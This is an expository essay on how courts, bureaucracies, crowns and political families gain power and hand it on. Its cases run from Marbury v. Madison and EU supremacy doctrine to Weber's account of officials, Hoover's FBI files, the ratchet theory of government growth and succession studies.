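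In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall held that Marbury had a right to the job but that the Court could not help him. The act of Congress that let him start his case in the Supreme Court conflicted with the Constitution, which limits the cases that can begin there. Marshall reasoned that judges have to say what the law is to decide a case, and that they must apply the Constitution when a statute conflicts with it. Madison had won, so the ruling gave President Thomas Jefferson's administration nothing to disobey, but it established that the Court could refuse to apply an act of Congress. The justices did not do so again until *Dred Scott v. Sandford* in 1857.

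In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court used Marshall's reasoning to claim much more authority than Marbury's case had required. Four years earlier, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Court had held that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and President Dwight Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort them in. The school board then asked to postpone desegregation for two and a half years. Arkansas officials claimed that *Brown* did not bind them because their state had not been a party to it.

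The justices unanimously refused the delay, and all nine signed the opinion. They cited the clause that makes the Constitution the supreme law of the land and Marshall's statement that judges say what the law is. From these they concluded that the Court's interpretation in *Brown* was itself supreme law, binding on every state official.

In *Marbury*, Marshall explained why a court may disregard a statute when it decides a case. The justices in *Cooper* (1958) used his words to bind people outside the case. One can accept Marshall's claim without accepting theirs. Abraham Lincoln, for example, accepted that *Dred Scott* bound the parties but refused to let it settle the government's policy on slavery. The *Cooper* justices nevertheless said that the country had accepted their position since *Marbury*. The law professor Michael Gerhardt, whose book Vermeule discusses in *Adrian Vermeule Reviews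 Michael J. Gerhardt's "The Power of Precedent"*, calls *Marbury* a "super-precedent" with unusual binding force.

The Court's legal authority grew faster than its practical influence. Faubus closed Little Rock's public high schools for the following school year. Fowler and Jeon note that just over 1 per cent of schools had desegregated by 1964, the year Congress passed the Civil Rights Act.

### Direct effect and supremacy in Europe

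The European Court of Justice made comparable claims within about eighteen months. The court interprets the law of what was then the European Economic Community and is now the European Union. A national judge who is unsure about that law can send the court a question and use the answer to decide the case.

In 1962 a Dutch tribunal referred a question to the European Court of Justice. The transport company Van Gend en Loos had paid an 8 per cent duty on a chemical imported from West Germany. It argued that the rate had previously been 3 per cent and that the European Economic Community's founding treaty forbade members to raise duties on each other's goods. The treaty did not say whether a private company could rely on this promise, and three of the six member governments argued that it could not. In 1963 the court ruled that it could. It described the Community as a new legal order for which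 the states had limited their sovereign rights, and whose subjects included individuals as well as states. Under this doctrine, which lawyers call *direct effect*, people can rely on a treaty rule in their own country's courts.

The ruling left open what national judges should do if their parliament passed a law that contradicted the treaty. The question reached the court in Luxembourg because a Milan lawyer, Flaminio Costa, had refused to pay a small electricity bill, arguing that Italy's nationalisation of the industry broke the treaty. The Italian government replied that an Italian judge had to apply Italian law and so had no question to refer to Luxembourg. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964) the court reused the idea that the states had limited their sovereignty and created a distinct legal system. It reasoned that rights under the treaty would mean little if any state could cancel them with a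 later statute, and concluded that Community law must prevail, a doctrine known as *supremacy* that the treaty did not state.

The two rulings fit Stone Sweet's loop well. Before 1963, enforcing the treaty was mainly a job for Community officials and for other governments, which had diplomatic reasons to hold back. Afterwards, any importer with a grievance could enforce it. National judges also gained power, because even a junior judge with a ruling from the court in Luxembourg could set aside an act of parliament. In 1978 the court built on *Costa* by telling national judges to set aside conflicting national laws without waiting for their constitutional court.

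Davies (2023), in *How the Court's path dependence affects its role as a relational actor*, argues that the European Court of Justice is unusual among supreme courts because it almost never retreats from a position or overturns a judgment. Governments could reverse its rulings by amending the treaties, but only unanimously. They have not done so, and a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007 recalls the court's case law on supremacy. National constitutional courts have been less compliant. Germany's has long reserved the right to review European acts, and in 2020 it refused to follow the European court's ruling on the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds.

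### The life of a precedent in citations

To measure how American precedents gain and lose importance, Fowler and Jeon mapped the 220,500 citations among all 30,288 majority opinions in the Supreme Court's official reports from 1754 to 2002, a series that begins with some older Pennsylvania cases. Hardly any eighteenth-century opinions cited an earlier case. The share that did began to rise around 1800 and levelled off at about 90 per cent by 1900. *Marbury* was therefore decided before the justices routinely followed precedent.

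The researchers gave each opinion an authority score, which is higher when more later opinions cite it and when those opinions are well grounded in important cases. They also gave each opinion a hub score, which is high if it cites many authoritative cases. The scores come from citations alone, yet they agree closely with experts' lists of landmark decisions.

On average, a precedent took 25 to 27 years to reach its highest authority score. Landmark cases took about as long as ordinary ones, but their scores rose much higher and then fell more slowly, losing an average of 40 per cent in the 20 years after the peak, compared with 54 per cent for other cases. Most justices who decided an important case would therefore have been near the end of their careers, or gone, when its authority peaked.

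Decisions also lose influence without anyone overruling them, as newer rulings replace them or the law becomes too settled to produce cases. In the nineteenth century, rulings about contracts gave way to rulings about commerce, which were later displaced by cases about civil liberties. Overruling is rare. Fowler and Jeon cite counts totaling 252 overruled precedents, fewer than one per hundred opinions in their data. The justices tended to overrule important cases, with an average authority score at the time four times that of other cases. Within about ten years, the overruling decision was on average more important than the one it replaced.

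Opinions that overruled a precedent had hub scores about five times as high as others, though the gap shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for the date and the overruled case. The more important the overruled case was, the more heavily the justices relied on other precedents to justify overruling it. Fowler and Jeon suggest the justices do this to protect the Court's legitimacy.

The scores measure how justices use cases in their opinions, which is related to power but not the same. An opinion that attacks a precedent still counts as citing it. Schmid, Chen and Desmarais also object in *Generative Dynamics of Supreme Court Citations* that such research treats citations as if they arose independently, although a lawyer who cites one case often cites its companions. The data also cannot show whether a precedent causes a decision or is only cited to support it, since respectable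 precedents often exist on both sides.

### Who gained when the Court ended deference to agencies

In 1984, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* that when a statute was unclear, judges had to accept a government agency's reading of it if that reading was reasonable. The ruling shifted power from judges to agencies, and through them to the president, who appoints their leaders.

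Fishing companies challenged the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, after the government required them to pay for the observers it placed on their boats. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six justices overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and quoted Chief Justice John Marshall's words from *Marbury v. Madison*. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan accused the majority of turning itself into the country's "administrative czar".

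The majority replied to Kagan that interpreting statutes had always been the judges' job, so the Court was only taking back what it should never have given up. Either way, the decision clearly shifted power from agencies to judges, who could now decide questions that *Chevron* had required them to leave to agencies. It also gave companies a new reason to sue, since courts no longer had to accept an agency's reasonable answer. But earlier decisions made under *Chevron* remained in force, and Congress can still give an agency discretion in plain words. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, so the change mattered most in the lower courts.

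### Who gained when the Court let the president fire agency heads

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 to police unfair competition. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, without alleging any of these. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the firing was unlawful. Congress later created dozens of agencies whose leaders had similar protection.

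In March 2025 Trump fired the Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on removal was unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, used the Court's own later rulings to argue against keeping *Humphrey's Executor*. That 1935 decision had depended on the idea that the Commission used no executive power, meaning the power to carry out the law. The Court held in 1976 that suing to enforce the law is an executive task, and in 1983 that making rules under a statute is too. In 1988 it acknowledged that people would now regard the Commission's powers as at least partly executive. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the precedent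 to new kinds of agency. In 2026 Roberts wrote that keeping the precedent would mean departing from almost every case on the subject since. He also cited *Loper Bright* for the point that an unpredictable precedent undermines the values stare decisis is meant to protect.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the same cases differently. The 1988 decision had upheld protection from removal for an independent prosecutor. In 2020 Roberts had suggested that Congress could cure the defect in an agency with a single director by giving it several members, like the Trade Commission. The majority had also cited conflicting lower-court decisions as evidence that nobody knew how to apply *Humphrey's Executor*. Sotomayor answered that the confusion was recent and that the Court had caused it with emergency orders in 2025 that let such firings stand. If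 she is right, the majority helped create one of its own reasons for overruling the precedent.

The president gained most directly. Trump welcomed the decision as "greatly increasing Presidential Power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* places the decision in a line of rulings that constrain regulators, but the agencies' powers remain. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote that those powers "have just been reassigned to the President". They include the powers to write rules, judge disputes and enforce the law. Congress granted them by simple majorities, often expecting the agencies to be independent, and it would probably have to override a veto to take them back.

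Sotomayor argued that Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling for ninety years, which is usually a reason to keep a precedent. Roberts compared that argument to adverse possession, the rule that lets a squatter gain ownership of land by occupying it openly for long enough, and held that no branch can acquire another's constitutional power that way. His view of long practice is much stricter than the view presidents' lawyers take when they defend the use of force.

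The Court also gained power, though less visibly, because judges will now decide many more disputes about removal. Sotomayor complained that the Court "forgets its place", since for most of the country's history it had left these disputes mainly to Congress and the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists questions the ruling left open, including the status of lower-ranking officers and perhaps civil servants. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the Fed's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow and based on Trump's failure to let the governor argue her case. Any other agency seeking an exception will have to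 persuade judges that its own history is distinct enough.

Gorsuch wants the Court to go further and limit how much lawmaking power Congress may hand over, since he doubts that Congress can undo the problem itself. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still abolish agencies or reduce their powers. It could also bar a commission from acting without a quorum, which would let the Senate stall the commission by refusing to confirm new members.

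### Whether precedent restrains judges or empowers them

Defenders of stare decisis usually describe it as a restraint on judges. The Federalist Society's *"Stare Decisis" and the Separation of Power* notes that voters can remove presidents and members of Congress but not federal judges, who in effect hold their jobs for life, and argues that precedent gives judges a public source of law to follow in place of their own preferences. Overruling is rare, which supports this argument, but its rarity probably understates how freely judges treat precedents, because the Court can weaken a decision for decades without overruling it, as it did with *Humphrey's Executor*.

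An earlier decision may rule out some outcomes, but *Precedent as Permission* emphasizes that it also identifies outcomes a judge can lawfully choose. The justices in *Cooper* used *Marbury* this way. *Marbury* did not require them to claim that their interpretations bound every official, but it helped them make the claim look like established law.

Another defence of restraint is that it serves the justices' self-interest, since a justice may respect other people's precedents so that they will respect hers. Vermeule doubts that this is stable, because a side that gains the upper hand may do what it expects the other side would have done in its place. The six justices in *Slaughter* had the votes to overrule, and fear that a later majority might overrule their own decisions did not stop them.

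The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about the judge and the other about the court. A judge who follows *Costa* has less freedom than she would without it, but her ruling confirms her court's authority over national law. Precedent can thus restrain each judge while the court's power grows. It restrains the court as a whole less well, because the justices decide when to make an exception. In 2024 they made one that removed a limit on judges, and in 2026 they made one that turned a matter Congress had long been free to arrange into a question for the courts.

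Two rulings cannot establish that courts overrule precedents mainly to gain power, and there are clear counterexamples. In 1937 the Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage for women, overruled a 1923 decision, and soon largely stopped striking down economic regulation. President Roosevelt was pressing Congress to let him add justices when the Court issued the ruling, but the justices had voted on the case before he announced the plan. In 2022 the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected a right to abortion since 1973, and left most decisions about abortion to legislatures. The 1937 and 2022 rulings both reduced what judges decide, though a later majority could overrule them too.

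## How files and permanent staff give a bureaucracy power over its temporary chiefs

*Trump v. Slaughter* allows a president to replace the leaders of agencies that Congress had tried to make independent, but each new leader will arrive knowing less about the agency than most of its staff. The staff know which cases are open, what earlier leaders tried and where the papers are, and many of them will still be there when the new leader has gone. Presidents and courts enlarge their authority through acts that others can see and dispute, but officials can gain influence less visibly because their chief depends on them to find out what the agency is doing.

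### Weber's expert and his amateur minister

The classic account of this advantage is in Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published after his death in 1920. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises his model as a disciplined, rule-bound hierarchy of professional public servants. Weber called it an "ideal type", a term that doesn't imply approval. *Max Weber and the Analysis of Modern Bureaucratic Organization* (Lutzker, 1982) explains that he wanted a precise list of characteristics to compare with real organisations, and that he based it largely on the German civil service.

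In this model, rules give each office a fixed area of responsibility, its "competence", and a limited power to give orders within it. Trained officials hold the posts as a career, usually for life. They draw a salary, own neither the post nor its equipment, and cannot choose their successors. A higher office supervises a lower one but does not normally take over its work, and when an official leaves, someone else fills the vacancy. Officials write down their decisions, including those made in conversation, and keep the papers.

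A ministry's files and permanent staff can put its minister at a disadvantage. Suppose a new agriculture minister wants to end a subsidy. The rules make one section of the ministry responsible for subsidies, so its staff must draft the order. They tell her that a predecessor tried this eight years ago and backed down after farmers sued. She cannot easily tell whether the law is an obstacle or the staff drafted the earlier order badly, because the people advising her also wrote the file. If they take a year over a new draft, she may have moved to another ministry before it is ready, even though nobody disobeyed her.

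Weber compares the political master of a bureaucracy, whether a king, a parliament or an electorate, to a "dilettante facing the expert". In Prussia, Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. In Germany, Otto von Bismarck spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, and was surprised to see them carry on after he resigned as though nothing much had happened. The serfdom story shows officials defeating their ruler, but the Bismarck story is evidence only that the offices would continue without him, not that officials controlled policy.

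Weber qualified his argument more than people who quote him usually do. He pointed out that a group can be indispensable without being powerful, as slaves were in slave economies. He left open whether officials' power was increasing in modern states. A ruler could set experts against one another in a council, or replace an uncooperative official with one of the many who wanted promotion. An occupying army only had to replace the people at the top, because the staff would keep working for whoever controlled them. Officials have a strong advantage over an amateur chief, but they do not always get their way.

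### Knowledge of the subject and knowledge from the files

Weber distinguished two kinds of knowledge that officials have. *Fachwissen* is knowledge of a subject, such as tax law or animal disease, gained through training. *Dienstwissen* is knowledge gained by handling the office's cases and reading its documents. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, an English translation of part of the same work, Weber argues that technical knowledge alone gives officials extraordinary power, and that they add to it through experience in office and a store of documents that only they have.

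A minister can reduce the first disadvantage by hiring her own economist or vet, but she cannot hire an outsider who already knows what the ministry promised a farmers' union twelve years ago. This institutional memory grows as long as the office keeps working, and a new official can learn it from colleagues and files within months. The office can therefore keep it through a complete change of staff if its records are good enough.

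Officials protect this advantage through secrecy. Weber accepted that diplomats and soldiers must conceal some things, but he thought officials kept far more secret than their work required, because a badly informed parliament is easier to resist. He called the "office secret" a specific invention of bureaucracy.

Weber thought that a bureaucracy depended on its files, but even more on the habit of following rules, which officials and the public shared. He therefore considered it naive of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin's followers to hope to end domination by destroying official documents. The habit would remain, which helps explain how an administration can restart after a war or revolt.

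The same advantage can protect the public from a bad minister. Du Gay's *The Bureaucratic Vocation* argues that public bureaucracy is a cornerstone of representative government and that its practices and ethics help secure people's rights and freedoms. A career official who insists on the written procedure may hinder a minister's attempts to punish her opponents as well as her sensible reforms.

### An archive that served one minister

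Rulers used written records to control people long before modern bureaucracies existed. Yale (2015), in *The History of Archives*, calls archives a "key technology of rule" and gives the example of Jean-Baptiste Colbert, who dominated the government of Louis XIV of France from the 1660s until his own death in 1683. Drawing on the historian Jacob Soll, she describes how Colbert collected papers from the departments he controlled, including finance, the navy and foreign affairs, and constantly demanded new reports. He based the kingdom's accounts and many of his decisions on this archive.

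Colbert's investigation of the nobility shows how requiring written proof could give officials power. Nobles were generally exempt from the *taille*, the main direct tax, and many families had claimed noble rank without being entitled to it. In the 1660s royal commissioners ordered families to produce documents proving their status, generally back to 1560. Families that could not do so paid a fine and lost their exemption, so a family whose papers had burned could be treated like one that had lied. The officials then listed the families they had accepted, so their successors could check a claim without investigating it again. The commissioners' authority came from the king, but the demand for documents let them decide thousands of individual claims.

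Few people could consult Colbert's archive, which was his private property even though he had assembled it for the state. Louis learned much of what he knew about his kingdom through Colbert. But the archive gave Colbert power only while his offices entitled him to add to it. When he died, his son, the Marquis de Seignelay, inherited the collection, but the king divided Colbert's responsibilities among several families. Seignelay had no authority to demand papers from ministries he did not run, and the family could no longer keep the archive up to date. According to Yale, ministers kept collecting documents, often to use against one another, but none tried to assemble a universal state archive.

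English diplomats of the period also treated their papers as their own. Before William Trumbull left to become ambassador in Constantinople in the late seventeenth century, he copied every document he could find about relations with the Ottomans. His predecessor, Lord Chandos, who wanted to delay or prevent the appointment, refused to let Trumbull see his archive. Trumbull could take over the embassy, but much of what earlier ambassadors had learned remained in private hands. The office was not fully separate from its holder as long as departing officials could take the office's records home.

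### How the Post Office won room to act

Officials who know more than a minister still need money and legal authority, which politicians can refuse. Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) examines how some American agencies overcame this problem, using three federal departments between 1862 and 1928. Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when its officials act on their own preferences and politicians go along, even though the politicians would prefer a different action or none. For an agency to reach this position, its officials need their own aims, the ability to carry them out, and a good reputation among groups with different politics. A politician who attacks an agency with such a reputation risks offending many kinds of voters.

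The Post Office was an unlikely place for permanent staff to gain power. It had more jobs for the winning party to hand out than any other department, and the postmaster general who led it was often a party manager who soon moved on. But clerks in its Railway Mail Service, who sorted letters on moving trains, had to memorise the routes to thousands of post offices. Their superiors tested them regularly, and an untrained party worker was of little use. In Carpenter's account, the service gave the department experienced managers and a reputation for competence.

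Congress tightened its ban on obscene mail in 1873, and the campaigner Anthony Comstock became a special agent to enforce it. He did this for decades while one postmaster general after another left. Such work by postal inspectors also won the Post Office the support of many churches and moral reformers, and in 1890 Congress gave it stronger powers to keep lotteries out of the mail. But Comstock used the law against people who mailed information about contraception too, so the agency's autonomy reduced other people's freedom.

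Rural delivery gave the department a following among farmers, most of whom had previously had to collect their letters from a village post office. Postmaster General John Wanamaker proposed delivering mail to farms, but he left office in 1893 with little done, and his successor declined to spend the small sum Congress had provided. The next postmaster general began trial routes in 1896. Farmers petitioned for routes, and the department sent agents to inspect the roads. Each new route added households that would complain to their congressman if the service stopped. Congress made rural delivery permanent in 1902, even though it led to the closure of thousands of small post offices whose jobs congressmen had used to reward supporters.

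The department then won approval for services that powerful businesses opposed. Postmasters general had requested a savings bank since 1871, but bankers objected, and Congress did not create one until 1910. Express companies and rural shopkeepers opposed a government parcel service, but it began in 1913. Carpenter argues that Congress agreed because the department had shown that it could run large programmes and had supporters in both parties.

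It is hard to prove that politicians deferred to an agency, because they may have wanted the same thing all along. In *Congress and America's Political Development* (1999), for example, Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald argued that Republican leaders used rural delivery routes to help members of Congress who were in danger of losing their seats. Carpenter's explanation and theirs can both be partly true, since officials may have designed a service that congressmen then found useful. Carpenter's case is stronger because he also studied the Interior Department, which had a poor reputation and gained little autonomy. In 1905 Congress transferred the national forests from Interior to the Department of Agriculture, where the forester Gifford Pinchot had built a strong following.

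### What remained of Hoover's power

The Post Office's advantages passed from one postmaster general to the next, but much of the power at the Federal Bureau of Investigation belonged to one man, J. Edgar Hoover. He led the Bureau from 1924 until he died in May 1972. His superiors were temporary, since he served under eight presidents and outlasted more than a dozen attorneys general.

Hoover gave the Bureau a national fingerprint collection, a crime laboratory and better training for agents. He also kept sensitive files in his own office, including information about politicians' private lives. In 1962 he let the Kennedy administration know that agents had traced telephone calls between the White House and a woman who also knew the Chicago gangster Sam Giancana. He did not need to make a threat. President Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement in 1964, and President Richard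 Nixon considered removing him in 1971 but backed away.

Presidents probably had reasons besides fear of the files to keep Hoover. He was popular with the public for most of his career, and several presidents found it useful to ask him for information about their opponents. His secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed his personal files after his death, so historians cannot establish how much compromising material he had or how often he used it.

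Hoover's personal power did not pass to his successors. Patrick Gray, whom Nixon named acting director, resigned in less than a year after it emerged that he had burned papers connected with the Watergate scandal. A 1968 law already required the Senate to confirm Hoover's successor, and in 1976 Congress limited directors to a single ten-year term. That year Attorney General Edward Levi also issued guidelines restricting domestic security investigations, and the number of open cases fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by the end of 1976. President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into Comey's term, although no president had dared to dismiss Hoover.

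The Bureau kept its legal powers, field offices, laboratory, trained agents and most of its files. Later attorneys general relaxed Levi's guidelines, particularly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress had limited how long one person could serve as director, but the Bureau still regained freedom to investigate under directors who had little of Hoover's personal influence.

### Records that restrain officials

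Files gave Hoover power over other people, but they also gave investigators evidence against the FBI. In 1946 Morstein Marx, then at the federal Bureau of the Budget, made the general argument to American archivists in *The Role of Records in Administration*. Nobody can hold officials responsible for a decision without a way to reconstruct who made it and why. Memory is unreliable, and a legislature learns little from questioning officials who can make up their stories. He observed that the simplest way to escape responsibility has always been to alter or destroy the record.

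Good records can also help a new chief. Lutzker notes that in Weber's model, records make it possible to monitor individual officials' performance and to set precedents. A minister who can read the file on the failed subsidy reform depends less on what her staff tell her about it. Morstein Marx complained that departing political appointees often took "personal files" with them and defined "personal" broadly, which left gaps in the agency's institutional memory and fewer papers for the next appointee to consult. He also worried about disorganised and excessive files. When nobody else can find a document, the clerk who remembers where it is becomes more important.

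The FBI's history supports his argument about accountability. In March 1971 activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen documents to newspapers. One contained the word COINTELPRO, the name of a set of secret programmes to disrupt political groups. Hoover ended the programmes in April. A Senate committee under Frank Church later used the Bureau's own papers to document them, and reported that headquarters alone had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files.

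Bureau officials understood the danger of written records. When agents asked headquarters for permission to burgle a target, officials marked the request "Do Not File" and kept it out of the central index so that they could destroy it later. The Church Committee learned of this procedure from a 1966 memorandum that had survived in Hoover's office files.

Such records restrain officials only if someone outside the office can read them. It took a burglary to expose COINTELPRO, and the Senate investigated thoroughly only after Hoover was dead. Weber wanted parliament to have its own means of obtaining information from officials. *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities* describes the resulting legal tradition in Germany, where both the Weimar constitution of 1919 and the present one let parliament hold inquiries and take evidence with powers like those of criminal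 investigators. These inquiries still depend on someone having written the evidence down, and an official who expects one may decide things by telephone and leave a thinner record.

### Whether government keeps what it gains in a crisis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs extended the argument about accumulation to government as a whole. He argued that American government grows in wars and depressions and never fully shrinks back. People demand action, and officials take on new powers but give up only some of them when the emergency passes. Government is therefore already larger when the next crisis begins. This is the *ratchet* claim, named after a wheel that can turn in only one direction.

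Some of Higgs's best evidence comes from laws. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War. President Franklin Roosevelt cited it in March 1933, in peacetime, when he closed every bank in the country. An appeals court later upheld Nixon's import surcharge under the same act. Congress did not confine the act's main emergency powers to wartime until 1977, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which replaced it for other emergencies, was also broad.

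The evidence from federal spending is less consistent. Spending was about 10 per cent of the American economy in 1940 and exceeded 40 per cent during the Second World War. By 1948 it had fallen to between 11 and 12 per cent, so almost all of the increase since 1940 had gone. It was still well above the 1929 level of about 3 per cent, but most of that growth came from the Depression. Spending rose again to about 20 per cent during the Korean War and never returned to the 1948 level.

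A statistical test has to compare spending after a crisis with an estimate of what it would have been without one. Researchers usually base that estimate on the earlier trend, so their results depend on the years they choose. Karen Rasler and William Thompson (1985), in *War Making and State Making*, studied four major powers and found that the largest wars, which they call global wars, tended to raise spending and taxes permanently, while smaller wars generally had weaker or temporary effects. Andrew Young and Jamie Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, examined financial and economic crises in dozens of countries since the 1960s and found no strong evidence that these crises generally made government larger. Both findings can be true if very large wars have effects that banking or currency crises do not, but together they do not support a ratchet that works in every emergency.

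Higgs could fairly reply that spending is a poor measure, since a law that gives officials new authority, such as the 1917 act, may cost nothing until someone uses it. But looking at legal powers instead makes his claim harder to test, because there is no agreed way to add them up, and a historian who looks for powers that survived a crisis will find some.

Many emergency powers did not survive. The Post Office ran the country's telephone and telegraph companies for a year from 1918 and then returned them to their owners. The government also gave back the railways it had taken over in the First World War. The Office of Price Administration, which rationed goods and controlled prices in the Second World War, had closed by the end of 1947. Accounts of how government grew rarely mention these cases, because researchers who start with today's powerful agencies and trace their history backwards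 miss those that did not survive.

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 federal organisations it identified in 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 per cent of agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997. The results may differ because Kaufman's organisations had already survived long enough to be on his 1923 list, whereas Lewis followed new agencies from the start. Lewis also found that changes in political control were a major cause of closures, so newly elected politicians can close agencies their predecessors created.

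## How crowns and political families hand on what earlier holders gained

Weber's officials could not choose their successors, but the head of a dynasty usually raises the next one and often helps him into office. He also has a stronger reason than most officeholders to enlarge the office, because his own child may hold it next. His gains can pass on through a surname, money, friends and training, as well as through the office's files. AI developers do something distantly similar when they train a new model on an older one's output.

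### The king who never dies

A king's gains reach his heir only if people accept that the Crown's rights outlive him. English lawyers faced a similar question under Elizabeth I, whose half-brother Edward VI had leased out Duchy of Lancaster land while still a minor. An ordinary landowner could have escaped a lease made at that age, but the lawyers decided that the king's was valid. They reasoned, according to Edmund Plowden's report, that a king has a *body natural*, which may be young, foolish or ill and will die, and a *body politic*, which has none of these weaknesses. The body politic "wipes away every imperfection" of the body natural, according to a passage reprinted by Library of Social Science. Lawyers called a king's death his "demise", meaning that the body politic had moved from one natural body to another.

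*The King's Two Bodies* (Kantorowicz, 1957) traces this doctrine back to the Middle Ages. The doctrine preserved the Crown's obligations along with its powers, so Elizabeth could not escape a lease on the ground that the king who made it had been a child. It also separated the office from its holder so completely that in 1642 Parliament could claim to defend the king's authority while raising an army against Charles I in person.

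In practice the Crown did not always pass smoothly. Early medieval English kings dated their reigns from their coronations, and the king's peace, the protection that made a crime an offence against the king, lapsed when he died. When Henry III died in November 1272, his son Edward I was returning from a crusade. The leading nobles proclaimed the new king's peace within days, although he did not reach England until August 1274. Until a statute of 1867 changed the rule, a monarch's death still ended a Parliament, at once or within six months. By then, according to *The King's Two Bodies as Lamentation* (Shoemaker, 2017), the old doctrine of the king's two bodies had become an object of ridicule.

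### Why the identity of the heir matters

Under the doctrine, the Crown could pass to an heir, but people still had to agree on who the heir was. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes a European monarch's death as the start of a dangerous period that ended only when a new ruler was secure. Rival candidates also had to buy support, which could be expensive for the Crown. From 1573 the Polish nobility elected its kings and made each accept written limits on his power. The princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor imposed similar terms from 1519. In such systems, a change of holder gave others a chance to take power back from the office.

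Naming an heir early avoids this contest, but the heir gains from the king's early death and may have the support to bring it about. If nobles don't know who will rule next, they have little reason to stay loyal to an ageing king, because he cannot promise that anyone will reward them after he dies. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that *primogeniture*, inheritance by the eldest son, eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next and a son is usually young enough to wait.

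In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared how often monarchs were deposed under primogeniture, election by the elite, and agnatic seniority, in which the throne passes to the king's brothers before his sons. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents removed or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war.

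| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within each of the 12 states that changed their succession rule. After controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the previous ruler's fate, they found that a monarch's risk of deposition was about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. However, they counted a new succession law only if a ruler came to the throne under it and lasted a year. This may exaggerate the difference, because attempts at primogeniture that collapsed immediately do not count against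 it.

Primogeniture did not try to choose the ablest candidate. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed rulers more often in states with primogeniture than in others, perhaps because it put more inexperienced kings on the throne. Later the pattern reversed. Of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout, 10 survived to the end of the period and only one of the other nine was conquered, while all 11 that kept election or seniority lost their independence. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which summarises a later book on 27 monarchies, reports that civil wars at successions were also less common under primogeniture.

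These studies measure how safe kings were, not how much power the Crown had. The link between the two is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a king who expects to keep his throne and leave it to his son has reason to build an army or a treasury whose benefits will take decades to appear.

### Members of Congress and their relatives

Elected politicians cannot leave a seat to their children, yet 17 members of the Breckinridge family served in the US Congress between 1789 and 1978. Holding office may have helped later Breckinridges win, or the family may have had the talent and wealth to win anyway. Comparing the children of longer- and shorter-serving politicians cannot separate these explanations, because a gifted politician is likely to serve longer and to have gifted children.

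Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009), in *Political Dynasties*, got round this by comparing members of the House of Representatives who barely won their first re-election bid with those who barely lost. Luck largely decides extremely close races, so the two groups should be similar. They left out members who already had a relative in Congress, those who died in office and those born after 1910, whose relatives might not yet have had time to run.

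Among members who won by less than 2.5 points, 8.2 per cent later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 3.6 per cent of those who lost by a similar margin. Each group had only about 260 people, so these percentages represent roughly 22 people and 9 people. The researchers then used every race within 25 points, adjusting for the margin and for losers who later returned to Congress, and estimated that serving more than one term roughly doubled the chance of a relative following. A second test used how other members of the same party fared in the same state and year, since a good year for the party can carry a weak candidate. It gave a similar but less certain estimate.

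Inherited talent therefore cannot fully explain American dynasties, because winning a close election does not change a family's genes. The study does not establish what advantage the extra years in office gave these families. Members with an earlier relative in Congress were more likely to represent the state where they were born, which suggests that local contacts or a familiar name mattered. They were also less common in states where the two parties were evenly matched. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that party leaders in safe states are freer to favour people they know.

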